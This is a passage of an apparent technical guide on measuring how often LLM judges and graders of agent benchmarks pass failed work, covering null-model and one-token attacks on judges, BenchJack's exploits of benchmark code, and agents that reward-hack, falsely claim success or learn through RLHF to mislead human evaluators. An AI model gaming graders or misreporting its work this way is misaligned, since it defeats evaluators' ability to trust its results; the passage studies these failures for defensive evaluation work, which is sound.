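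A column's total depends entirely on which failing submissions the tester chose to write, so the strictest check's 100 passes out of 350 are not a false-positive rate. Measuring that rate on real failures requires real attempts with human labels. Even if a grader passes none of 50 submissions, its true pass rate on similar ones could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

The control, work that should pass, matters because without it a grader that rejected everything would look perfect. It can also expose faults in how the work reaches the grader. At Scale AI, a judge scored a financial memo known to be perfect at only 0.5, because the software that prepared the judge's input had left out the charts. When Shi and colleagues added a step that described the charts, the score rose to 0.98.

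### Empty replies and lists of everything

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. A second agent, which outputs the entire database, passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The additional passes come from tasks where the grader searches the reply for a piece of text from the database, which this agent's reply always includes.

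These trivial agents look even better on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of reliability, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds on all k attempts. A real agent's score tends to fall as k rises, because the agent sometimes fails a task it passed before. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its score stays at 38% for any k.

WebArena has a similar problem with tasks whose expected answer is "N/A". Its judge accepts an empty reply to these as correct, so an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark. In both benchmarks, the grader can't distinguish a correct refusal from a failure to attempt the task.

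Benchmark makers rarely publish the results of this test. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the scores of trivial agents, but they gave only one of the ten benchmarks they assessed credit for doing so. That benchmark was GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, whose makers had reported how well a search engine did.

### Fixed replies

The best-known experiment with fixed replies is *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, October 2024), which tested chat benchmarks rather than agent benchmarks. One was AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark at the time, which used GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction. After the benchmark's correction for length, one null model won 86.5% of the comparisons, while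 the best verified real model at the time won 57.5%.

The simple version of this test would not have found the weakness. Zheng and colleagues first tried replies containing only self-praise, such as a claim to meet every criterion, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's prompt and confused the judge about what it was comparing. The researchers then improved that reply with an automated search. A fixed reply such as "The task is complete" therefore tests whether a judge accepts an empty answer, but not whether it can withstand a deliberate attack.

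Some judges accept replies that have no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and produced only short openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten replies without content, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in several languages. They gave each judge a question, the correct answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply matched the answer. The questions came from five datasets, three of them mathematical.

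Since none of the replies had any content, every acceptance was an error. The table gives the percentage of replies that some of the judges accepted.

| Judge | Average | Worst reply on any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst with a blank space, which it accepted as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in a high-school mathematics set. Larger models weren't necessarily harder to fool, as Qwen2.5-72B did far worse than the 7B model from the same family. Asking the judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the larger Qwen model's average rate of accepting wrong answers to 50.9%, but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%.

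These errors are easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test. On 500 answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which most evaluators would consider excellent. But those answers were another model's genuine attempts at the questions, so the result was little evidence of how Qwen2.5-72B would grade an answer containing only a colon.

Zhao and colleagues largely removed the weakness by training. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and still agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did.

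Some newer judges lack this weakness, but a recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven openly available judges with 14 degenerate replies to each of 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14. The older and much smaller xVerify, trained specifically to check answers, accepted each reply on at most 0.4% of problems.

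Training a model specifically to grade can also make it easier to fool. One of the seven judges was a small DeepSeek model, and another was a version of it that other researchers had trained further as a grader. The trained version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted a single opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Neither study tested the leading closed models of 2026, so anyone who uses one as a judge should run the test rather than assume it will pass.

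### Claims without work, and half the work

Graders of agents' work usually have more to look at than a short answer, and a good one can reject crude failures completely. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, ran a battery on a grader at Meta that compares an agent's code patch with the one that the company's engineers actually adopted. They used 142 tasks:

| Submission | Share that the grader passed |
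|---|---|
| The engineers' own patch | 100% |
| A patch that only adds a comment | 0% |
| A patch from a different task | 0% |
| Meaningless padding of the right size | 0% |
| Changes to only half of the files | 8–28% |

Some of the half-finished patches that passed may have been graded correctly, since the first half of a change can contain the essential fix and the second half only supporting edits. A tester has to read these patches before counting their passes as grader errors.

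The control in this battery was also easy to pass, because a grader that compares patches with the engineers' version will accept that version. Three engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts on real attempts and judged five to be wrong. In all five, the grader had rejected an agent's work over details that were not in the task description. A better control would include correct solutions that differ from the engineers' version.

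Shahidi and colleagues separately tested whether a confident claim of success could earn a pass, using a 40-task benchmark whose grader also read the trajectory. Claude Opus 4.8 normally passed 76% of these tasks. When they instructed it to make no edits and then announce success, it passed none, and the grader pointed out the false claim every time.

They also built a grader that saw only the agent's account of its work and none of the code. It passed 90% to 96% of attempts by four models, while the real grader had passed 64% to 73%. Its average scores still ranked the stronger model above the weaker one in all five comparisons. A grader that never checks the work can therefore produce a plausible ranking, which developers often take as a sign that a benchmark works. A single false claim from the battery would have exposed this grader.

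### One planted defect

The last submission in the battery is correct work with one important thing changed, and many graders that catch cruder failures miss it. Shi and colleagues used coding models to write 603 small checking programs for office tasks such as spreadsheets and financial memos. Every program gave full marks to the reference answer, which is the usual test before release. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the work for each of 38 tasks.

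None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted work, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but took off only between 0.4% and 10.7% of the score, because they averaged many checks. If a program gives equal weight to 20 checks, a memo whose only error is the headline figure scores 95%. The planted defect therefore tests both whether the grader detects an error and whether the error changes the verdict.

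Planting a defect in a trajectory is harder, because a change to one step has to be consistent with everything that follows. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, released by the research institute RAND, that automates much of this work. One language model plans the edits, another rewrites the agent's messages one at a time, and a third can check that the result now breaks the grading rules. The researchers applied the tool to 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents.

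GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 of the 16 edited transcripts correctly, while Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 correctly. That difference is too small to rank the judges. The more important finding is that reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts before they were realistic enough to use. Without that review, a tester might blame the judge for a badly made test.

### Checklists and automated audits

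Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions for a valid benchmark into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items by Kang's count, two of them about judges. Under O.c.1, there should be documented or experimental evidence that the judge is accurate, gives consistent verdicts and agrees with people. Under O.c.2, the judge should be designed to resist adversarial inputs and reward hacking. A judge can satisfy O.c.1 and fail O.c.2, as Qwen2.5-72B would have, because it had a kappa of 0.88 but tended to accept empty replies.

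The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. This is strong evidence that benchmarks need checking, but weak evidence about judges, because WebArena was the only one that used a language model as a grader. The paper is also inconsistent about WebArena. In the main text, WebArena falls short on O.c.1 for not validating its judge, but in the appendix's detailed assessment, it passes O.c.1 and fails O.c.2.

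A battery of bad work can show how the grader responds to it, but not whether an agent could interfere with the grader. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs, because the tests were stored where the agent could alter them.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that automates the search for such flaws in benchmarks. BenchJack directs a coding agent to look for eight kinds of weakness in a benchmark's evaluation code and confirm what it finds by getting a high score without doing the tasks. The paper reports 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and near-perfect scores on nine of them. The most damaging flaws arose where the agent and the grader shared an environment or the grader relied on files that the agent could change.

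The researchers then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. The patches blocked almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. One round of patching cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought that share below 10% on these four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, would need a redesign to separate the agent from the grader. A share of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and a stronger auditor might still find some.

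### What a clean result leaves open

A battery can show that a grader is bad, but a grader that rejects everything in it can still accept many real failures. The tester writes submissions that are wrong in a known and usually simple way, while a capable agent's failures tend to be long, detailed and mostly correct. One of the judges in Li's experiment, for example, would have looked strict or lenient depending on which agent's failures the tester had imitated.

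If a grader fails the test, that doesn't show that any agent on a leaderboard exploited the weakness. BenchJack looked for exploits because its designers told it to, whereas most agents attempt the task. Shi and colleagues advise evaluators to "never treat a weak rubric as proof of cheating" and to look for evidence in the trajectory instead. Some agents do exploit graders without being told to, so the possibility is worth checking.

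Before Lyu and colleagues taught their small model any of the 14 degenerate patterns, only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into one, and 300 steps of training against their most vulnerable judge produced no exploitation. They then trained the model to produce the patterns at various rates. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation followed, the model first exploited the pattern that scored highest when they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six of those runs. In one later experiment, a pattern that the judge accepted 61% of the time won out over one that it accepted 90% of the time, because the model produced the first at least 3.6 times as often.

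## Measuring the grader against human labels

To measure a grader's TPR and FPR, a tester needs real attempts by agents and people who decide which of them succeeded. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as success for each task, including which substitutes are acceptable.
2. Decide which error rates would disqualify the grader.
3. Sample attempts from every agent whose scores matter, from easy and hard tasks, and from both the grader's passes and its failures.
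4. Have two trained annotators label each attempt independently, without seeing the grader's verdict or the agent's name.
5. Ask a third annotator to settle disagreements, and record how often they occur.
6. Calculate the TPR, FPR, precision and Cohen's kappa, each with a confidence interval, and repeat the calculation for each agent.

### Collecting the labels

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with software tools and images, drew 20 trajectories at random from each of five agent configurations. Three experts labeled all 100 without seeing the judges' verdicts. They received exactly the information the judges had, so the comparison shows whether people would reach the same verdicts from it.

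Comparing a judge with annotators who see the same evidence is a fair test of its reasoning, but it can't reveal what the evidence leaves out. If they all see only the closing message, they may all believe that flight 212 is booked when it isn't. To establish whether the task was done, annotators need access to the reservation database, or at least to more than the judge saw.

A small validation can still be careful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of AI agents whose favors to one another bypass a workflow, checked its judge on 50 of 400 trajectories, drawn at random. The researchers took one task from each to avoid related cases. Two of them labeled every case from the raw transcripts and settled their disagreements without looking at the judge's labels. The judge matched the settled labels on what the agent had done in 98% of cases (kappa 0.97). With only 50 cases, though, the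 true agreement rate could be as low as about 90%.

Testers also need a rule for ambiguous attempts. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) counts them as agreeing with the judge and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are ambiguous and the judge matches the annotators on 68 of the other 80. Its agreement on the clear cases is 85%, but counting every ambiguous case in its favor raises the figure to 88%, and counting them all against it lowers the figure to 68%. Dropping the ambiguous cases is more honest than crediting the judge, but it removes the hardest cases from the test. A third annotator can often settle them, and if not, the tester can report the highest and lowest possible agreement.

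### Why raw agreement misleads

The example grader from the start, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, agrees with the reference labels on 83% of attempts when the agents succeed 30% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects that figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader passes 41% of attempts, and 30% truly succeed. If two raters independently passed attempts at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.41 × 0.30 = 12.3% of attempts and both fail 0.59 × 0.70 = 41.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 53.6%, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.63.

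The next table applies the same grader, with the same TPR and FPR, to agents that succeed more or less often.

| True success rate | Agreement | Precision | Kappa | Agreement of a grader that fails everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.5% | 19% | 0.25 | 95% |
| 30% | 83% | 66% | 0.63 | 70% |
| 70% | 87% | 91% | 0.69 | 30% |

Agreement hardly changes between the first two rows, while precision falls from 66% to 19%. On the hardest tasks, a grader that rejected everything would agree with the human labels more often than this one does, although its kappa would be zero. Precision and kappa both depend on how often the agents succeed, so neither measures the grader alone.

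The same effect appears in real measurements. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports results for a judge that reads screenshots from two benchmarks, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, the second of which tests work in scientific software. The judge's FPR was slightly lower on ScienceBoard (24.8% against 27.9%), but its precision was much lower (42.9% against 68.2%). The judge also recognized a smaller share of the successes on ScienceBoard, but most of the gap in precision comes from the lower success rate. The published figures imply that about 24% of the ScienceBoard attempts succeeded, compared with 44% on OSWorld.

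Two graders that agree with human labels equally often can also make opposite errors. In one test by Wang and colleagues, judges running on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL each judged 88.8% of phone tasks correctly. Their precision and true positive rates imply that the GPT-5.2 judge passed about 3% of failures and the Qwen judge about 14%. The Qwen judge was as accurate overall because it recognized many more of the successes.

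To find out which metric matters most for a leaderboard, Wang and colleagues tested how closely 30 combinations of judging method and model matched the human ranking of agents. The quality of a judge's ranking correlated with its balanced accuracy (0.87) but not with its precision (0.00). Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, so it contains the same information as the Youden index. Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy and ranking quality on the same trajectories, which may make the correlation stronger than it would be on new ones.

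A grader's consistency can't replace any of these figures. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge of customer-service attempts on τ²-bench gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it regraded an attempt, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Neither figure measures the judge's accuracy, because the first measures only consistency and the second depends on benchmark scoring that has errors of its own.

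### How many labels are enough

The precision of an estimated FPR depends on the number of failures in the sample, not the number of attempts. Suppose annotators find 100 real failures and the grader passed 8 of them. The estimated FPR is 8%, but another 100 failures could easily give a different figure. A simple way to calculate a 95% interval is to add two wrong passes and two correct rejections to the count:

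- The adjusted rate is 10/104 = 0.096.
- Its standard error is √(0.096 × 0.904 / 104) = 0.029.
- The interval is 0.096 ± 1.96 × 0.029, or about 4% to 15%.

A sample of 100 failures is modest, because its interval for the FPR runs from 4% to 15%, and graders at those two ends would produce quite different scores for a weak agent. The interval narrows to between 6% and 11% with 32 wrong passes among 400 failures, and widens to between about 1% and 26% with 2 among 25.

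These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but several agents usually try the same task, and one vaguely worded task can cause the grader to misjudge all of their attempts. The 931 trajectories that Wang and colleagues labeled cover only 289 tasks. To allow for this, the researchers drew whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculated the results many times. They found that many differences between judges were too small to trust. With GPT-5-mini, the most accurate method led the next by 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +1.9.

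A tester who mainly cares about wrong passes may want to label more of the attempts that the grader passed. That saves work, but it distorts the error rates unless the tester reweights the results. Suppose the example grader has passed 410 of 1,000 attempts and failed 590, and the annotators label 100 from each group:

| | Labeled success | Labeled failure | Each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
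| 100 attempts the grader passed | 66 | 34 | 4.1 attempts |
| 100 attempts the grader failed | 5 | 95 | 5.9 attempts |

Without weights, the FPR would be 34 / (34 + 95) = 0.26. The correct, weighted FPR is (34 × 4.1) / (34 × 4.1 + 95 × 5.9) = 0.20. Weighting also lowers the TPR, from 0.93 to 0.90. Precision needs no weights because it uses only the sampled passes, and 66 of those 100 were real successes. The TPR estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five successes that the grader missed.

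### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides human labels that later studies of judges have often reused. The labels cover 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, by agents running on four models. Six researchers with experience of web agents read the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. A second annotator labeled one agent's attempts at WebArena tasks and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

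The most precise of the 12 judges in the original study, a GPT-4o judge that read a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a TPR of 0.83. In one typical error, an agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased and passed the attempt.

The 70% figure is the GPT-4o judge's precision and does not mean that its FPR was 30%. Rosset and colleagues report that annotators marked 356 of the 1,302 attempts, or 27%, as successes. At that success rate, the judge's precision and TPR imply an FPR of about 0.14. The judge was therefore less lenient than the example grader, but most attempts failed, so even this FPR made three in ten of its passes wrong.

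The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had the opposite problem. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognized only 55.9% of the successes. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed, because the grader required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

Newer judges have exceeded 70% precision, mostly by becoming stricter. Xue and colleagues reached 82% precision with WebJudge running on o4-mini, but it rejected so many successes that its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 10.5 points on average. The GPT-4o version reached only 73.7% precision, but its estimates were off by an average of 5.9 points.

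*To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) reports the same pattern on 292 of the labeled attempts. Its generative judges had a precision of 77% to 89% but identified only 35% to 65% of the successes. These judges received no screenshots, which may explain some of the misses.

### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench in April 2026 to test graders of computer-use agents. All of its attempts come from one agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labeled 140 attempts at tasks from WebTailBench. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase practiced on ten attempts with known answers, then labeled 106 attempts at tasks from Online-Mind2Web. Two people labeled each of these attempts, and a third broke ties.

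The annotators gave each attempt two labels. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label records how well the agent worked given the circumstances, so an agent that did everything right but ran into a login page could earn a good process label and still fail on outcome. The table compares the graders with the outcome labels.

| Grader | Model | TPR, in-house | FPR, in-house | Kappa, in-house | TPR, Browserbase | FPR, Browserbase | Kappa, Browserbase |
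|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

Both older judges were much less lenient when run on a newer model, but they also missed more successes. The Universal Verifier, which checks each requirement against its own selection of screenshots, had the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets.

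The Universal Verifier's lead may be overstated. Its developer refined it over 32 experiments, guided by agreement with the in-house labels, so those 140 attempts are not an independent test. The Browserbase figures in the table use labels that the annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against their earlier labels, its FPR was still only 0.05, but its TPR was 0.38. The evidence that it rarely passes a failure is therefore strong, but the share of successes it recognizes remains uncertain.

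### The WebVoyager judge's record

The WebVoyager judge shows how a good validation result can go out of date. People have now checked it against human labels on several groups of agents:

| Year | Attempts | Judge's model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 300 by the WebVoyager agent | GPT-4V | 85.3% |
| 2025 | Five later agents on Online-Mind2Web | GPT-4o | 73.9% |
| 2025 | The same five agents | o4-mini | 78.7% |
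| 2026 | 140 by Fara-7B on WebTailBench | GPT-4o | 67% |
| 2026 | 106 by Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web | GPT-4o | 48% |

*WebVoyager* originally tested its grader on attempts that three human annotators had also labeled. The grader's agreement with their final labels, a kappa of 0.70, was about as high as the annotators' agreement with one another before they discussed the cases. But all the attempts came from the researchers' own agent, which could take at most 15 steps.

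These figures let us estimate the judge's original FPR. The judge passed 58.3% of the attempts, and people passed about 59% across the whole benchmark. If the 300 attempts had a similar success rate, agreement of 85.3% implies a TPR of about 0.87 and an FPR of about 0.17. By 2026, Rosset and colleagues had measured an FPR of 0.45 on one set and 0.60 on the other.

Harder tasks alone don't explain the decline. With a TPR of 0.87 and an FPR of 0.17, agreement would still be 84% if agents succeeded only 30% of the time. The switch from GPT-4V to GPT-4o isn't a likely cause either, because GPT-4o had a slightly higher kappa (0.72) on the original attempts. The agents, the websites, the length of the attempts and the people who decided what counted as success also changed. The last of these changes accounts for part of the 0.60, because the Browserbase annotators became stricter after reading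 the Universal Verifier's reasoning.

### Why a validation does not carry over

A false positive rate (FPR) measured on one agent may not hold for another. In AgentRewardBench, human annotators found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of WebArena tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. The best judge's success rates for them were 50.0% and 52.6%. It overstated the GPT-4o agent's rate by about 8 points and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's by about 19, which reversed their order. The benchmark's rule-based grader also reversed the order, because it understated the GPT-4o agent's rate by more than the Qwen2.5-VL agent's.

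Li analyzed the same labels and found that this judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on the agent. The evidence for differences between agents is weaker here than in Li's larger study of coding agents. A statistical test found such differences for only 5 of the 14 judges, and Li's criterion was half. Four agents are also too few to show whether stronger agents benefit more.

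Task difficulty had a clearer effect. Li found that the judges' average false-acceptance rate was 12.4% on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. This is probably because failures on solvable tasks are often near misses, such as booking the right flight on the wrong day. A judge validated on very hard tasks may therefore look stricter than it will be on easier ones.

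The choice of judge transfers to a new benchmark better than the judge's error rates do. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 30 judges on five phone benchmarks and tested it on a sixth, its rank ranged from first to ninth. On average, it was 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge for that benchmark. But the same four agents produced the attempts on all six benchmarks, so this is weak evidence about new agents. A judge that other researchers had trained on web attempts transferred less well to phones, where it did worse than every judge in the main comparison.

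Anyone using a grader therefore needs fresh labels whenever a new agent, kind of task or judge model enters the comparison. A few dozen failures from the new agent are enough to reveal a large change, such as a rise in FPR from 0.17 to 0.60, but not a small one.

### A threshold set in advance

A tester who sees the results before choosing a threshold can always find one that the grader meets. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *MA-Bench* by setting the criteria for accepting a judge in advance. In their benchmark, released in October, models analyze a military situation and write a brief. A judge then marks the brief against the 74 to 170 requirements that planning experts wrote for that situation.

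Four trained planners graded a sample of 190 of these pass-or-fail decisions. To enter the benchmark, a candidate judge had to meet two conditions:

- its kappa with the planners' majority had to be at least as high as the planners' average kappa with one another
- its F1 score for failed requirements had to reach 0.80

F1 combines recall (the share of failures marked by the planners that the judge also marked) and precision (the share of failures marked by the judge that the planners also marked). The chosen judge had an F1 of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.54, compared with a kappa of 0.43 among the planners. Judges running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did not qualify.

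The researchers were right to set the conditions in advance, but the conditions are weaker than they look. The judge's kappa of 0.54 excludes the 26 decisions on which the planners split evenly, and it measures agreement with the majority, which is a steadier standard than one planner's opinion. When the researchers treated the judge as a fifth planner, its average kappa with the others was 0.40, slightly below the planners' average with each other. They had also chosen the judge's prompt on the same sample, although the better prompt also won on a half that they had set aside beforehand.

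The F1 condition adds little. The planners marked 66% of the decisions as fails, so a judge that failed everything would have an F1 of about 0.80. Neither condition limits the FPR directly. For requirements about things a brief should contain, the published shares imply that the judge passed 12 of the 73 that the planners had failed, or 16%.

A gate for the booking benchmark could limit leniency by requiring the upper end of the FPR's 95% interval to be below 10%. With 100 labeled failures and the simple calculation above, the grader could wrongly pass at most three. The gate would also need a minimum TPR, because a grader that rejected everything would meet the FPR limit.

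### When the human labels are wrong

People also make mistakes, so a grader that disagrees with them is sometimes right. Rosset and colleagues had an expert reexamine 30 of the attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes. By their own guidelines, 8 of the 30 were failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

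The researchers call this a false-positive rate of 27%, but it is the share of labeled successes that were wrong, or 1 minus precision. The sample is small (the interval is roughly 14% to 44%), and only one expert reviewed it. Some of the disputes may also reflect stricter guidelines rather than oversights. If the 27% is right, a perfect grader would reject those attempts and appear to have a TPR of only 0.73. Some of the successes that strict judges seem to miss in AgentRewardBench may therefore be labeling errors.

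Errors like these are a particular problem if some agents are better than others at convincing people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. They used it to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training.

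The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false positive rate (the share of wrong answers they marked correct) rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. On programs it rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

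Wen and colleagues used older models, tight time limits and no agents, so these rates don't apply directly to a careful review of trajectories. But the result shows that human error can be differential, like a judge's. An agent whose training rewarded persuasive closing messages could have an advantage with annotators too. Annotators should be harder to persuade if they have enough time, access to the database and instructions to check claims against it.

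Another possible remedy is to show annotators a grader's reasoning so that they can reconsider. The Browserbase annotators did this after giving their blind labels, and they changed 34 of their outcome judgments, or 16.6%. In 31 of these cases they changed a success to a failure that the Universal Verifier had identified. The verifier's kappa with the labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63. (The 0.58 in the table above is an average over three runs.)

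The annotators' examples suggest that many of these changes were corrections. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator gave the agent credit for working methodically and setting the right filters, but the verifier's reasoning cited a cheaper car in the same search results. In another task, the agent found the names of some neighborhood maps but never gave them to the user. Anyone can check points like these against the trajectory.

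But 33 of the 34 changes moved toward the verifier's verdict, which would also happen if the annotators had deferred to it. The study can't separate the two explanations because it didn't show any annotators plausible but wrong reasoning. The rise in kappa is weak evidence that the verifier is accurate, since the labels moved toward the verdicts they were supposed to test.

The annotators' agreement with one another is also hard to interpret. Raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. This happened because the annotators now called fewer attempts successful, which raised chance agreement from about 53% to 63%, a larger increase than the one in raw agreement.

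A tester could measure how much annotators defer to the grader by giving some of them reasoning with a planted error, such as a cheaper Porsche that isn't in the search results. If they accept the false claim, the grader's reasoning is anchoring them. A simpler safeguard is to show a new annotator only the evidence, without the verdict, and ask them to check it. The tester should do this for passes as well as failures, because searching only for missed failures biases the labels toward failure. The blind labels should remain the main standard for any grader whose reasoning the annotators have read.

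## Looking for exploitation in agents' runs

Validating a grader measures its errors on one set of attempts. Those errors may be close to random, because nobody has selected the attempts for passing. But any process that favors passing attempts also favors wrong attempts that pass, so these become more common than they were in the validation set. This can happen when developers train an agent on the grader's verdicts, when someone runs many attempts and keeps one that passed, or when an agent finds a shortcut during a run.

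### Training on the grader's verdicts

Training can raise a grader's FPR without changing the grader. Suppose the booking agent makes 1,000 attempts and fails 700 of them. In 500 of the failures it reports that it has no booking, and the grader passes 20 of these. In the other 200 it falsely reports a booking, and the grader passes 120. The FPR is 140 out of 700, or 0.20, the same as for the earlier example grader.

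The developers now train the agent to imitate the attempts that passed. Of the 140 failures among them, 120 are false claims. If the agent copies that mix whenever it can't make a booking, 600 of its next 700 failures will be false claims, and the grader will pass 364 of the 700. The FPR will rise to 0.52 and the agent's score will rise from 41% to 63%, but it will still make only 300 real bookings. Real training works more gradually and usually teaches some real skill as well, but it also pushes the agent towards failures that the grader passes. Training has little effect on a loophole that the agent almost never hits, as Lyu and colleagues found with content-free answers.

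The training score can't reveal exploitation, because it rises whether or not the agent improves. Developers need a second measure that isn't used in training. Wen and colleagues compared their model's answers with the correct ones and found that accuracy had barely changed while human approval rose.

*BAITBENCH* built a second measure into its tasks, although its agents edited a program instead of being trained. Each agent wrote code to predict a value from a table of data, scored the code on a public test, and tried to improve the score. *BAITBENCH* then scored the final code on hidden data. In one task, the rows come in groups, such as several records from the same user, and each group has its own random offset. Ordinary features explain about 40% of the variation in the target, and the offsets explain another 40%. Code that looks up a group's earlier values can predict its offset on the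 public test, which contains the same groups. This doesn't work on the hidden data, where all the groups are new.

In classification runs that the judges labeled as hacks, accuracy was typically 25 points lower on the hidden data than on the public test, compared with half a point in the other runs. The judges saw both scores, so their labels were partly based on this gap. They were also instructed to count ordinary optimization as hacking if it happened to produce such a gap. The benchmark's overall hacking rate of 57.1% therefore doesn't mean that agents knowingly cheated that often. Of the 681 runs that both judges labeled as hacks, the agent questioned the validity of its method in 17%, and in 43% it identified the shortcut but presented it as a good strategy.

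Some developers respond by revising the grader as the agent changes. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) alternates between revising the grader and revising the agent. The grader scores the agent's work and writes a critique. Another agent then edits the grader's prompt or reusable instructions in odd-numbered rounds, and those of the task-solving agent in even-numbered rounds. The weights of the underlying models don't change. The edits use no reference answers, but after each round the researchers test the grader and the task-solving agent on separate labeled tasks and keep the best version of each. They report that both improved on all four benchmarks, including τ²-bench. The task-solving agent also did better than agents tuned by two earlier methods, even when those methods used the benchmarks' own reference graders.

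Revising the grader helps if the agent's failures have become too subtle for the old version to catch, but it makes the grader's scores harder to interpret. If the average score on the same work rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a round that edited only the grader, the rise shows only that the grader has become more generous. Over many rounds, the agent and grader could drift toward work that the grader scores highly but users don't like. Gao and colleagues got comparable results when they ran a fixed number of rounds and didn't use the labeled tasks to choose a version, so serious drift seems unlikely in their experiments. A developer using this method should still measure progress on labeled tasks instead of relying on the grader's scores.

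### Keeping an attempt that passed

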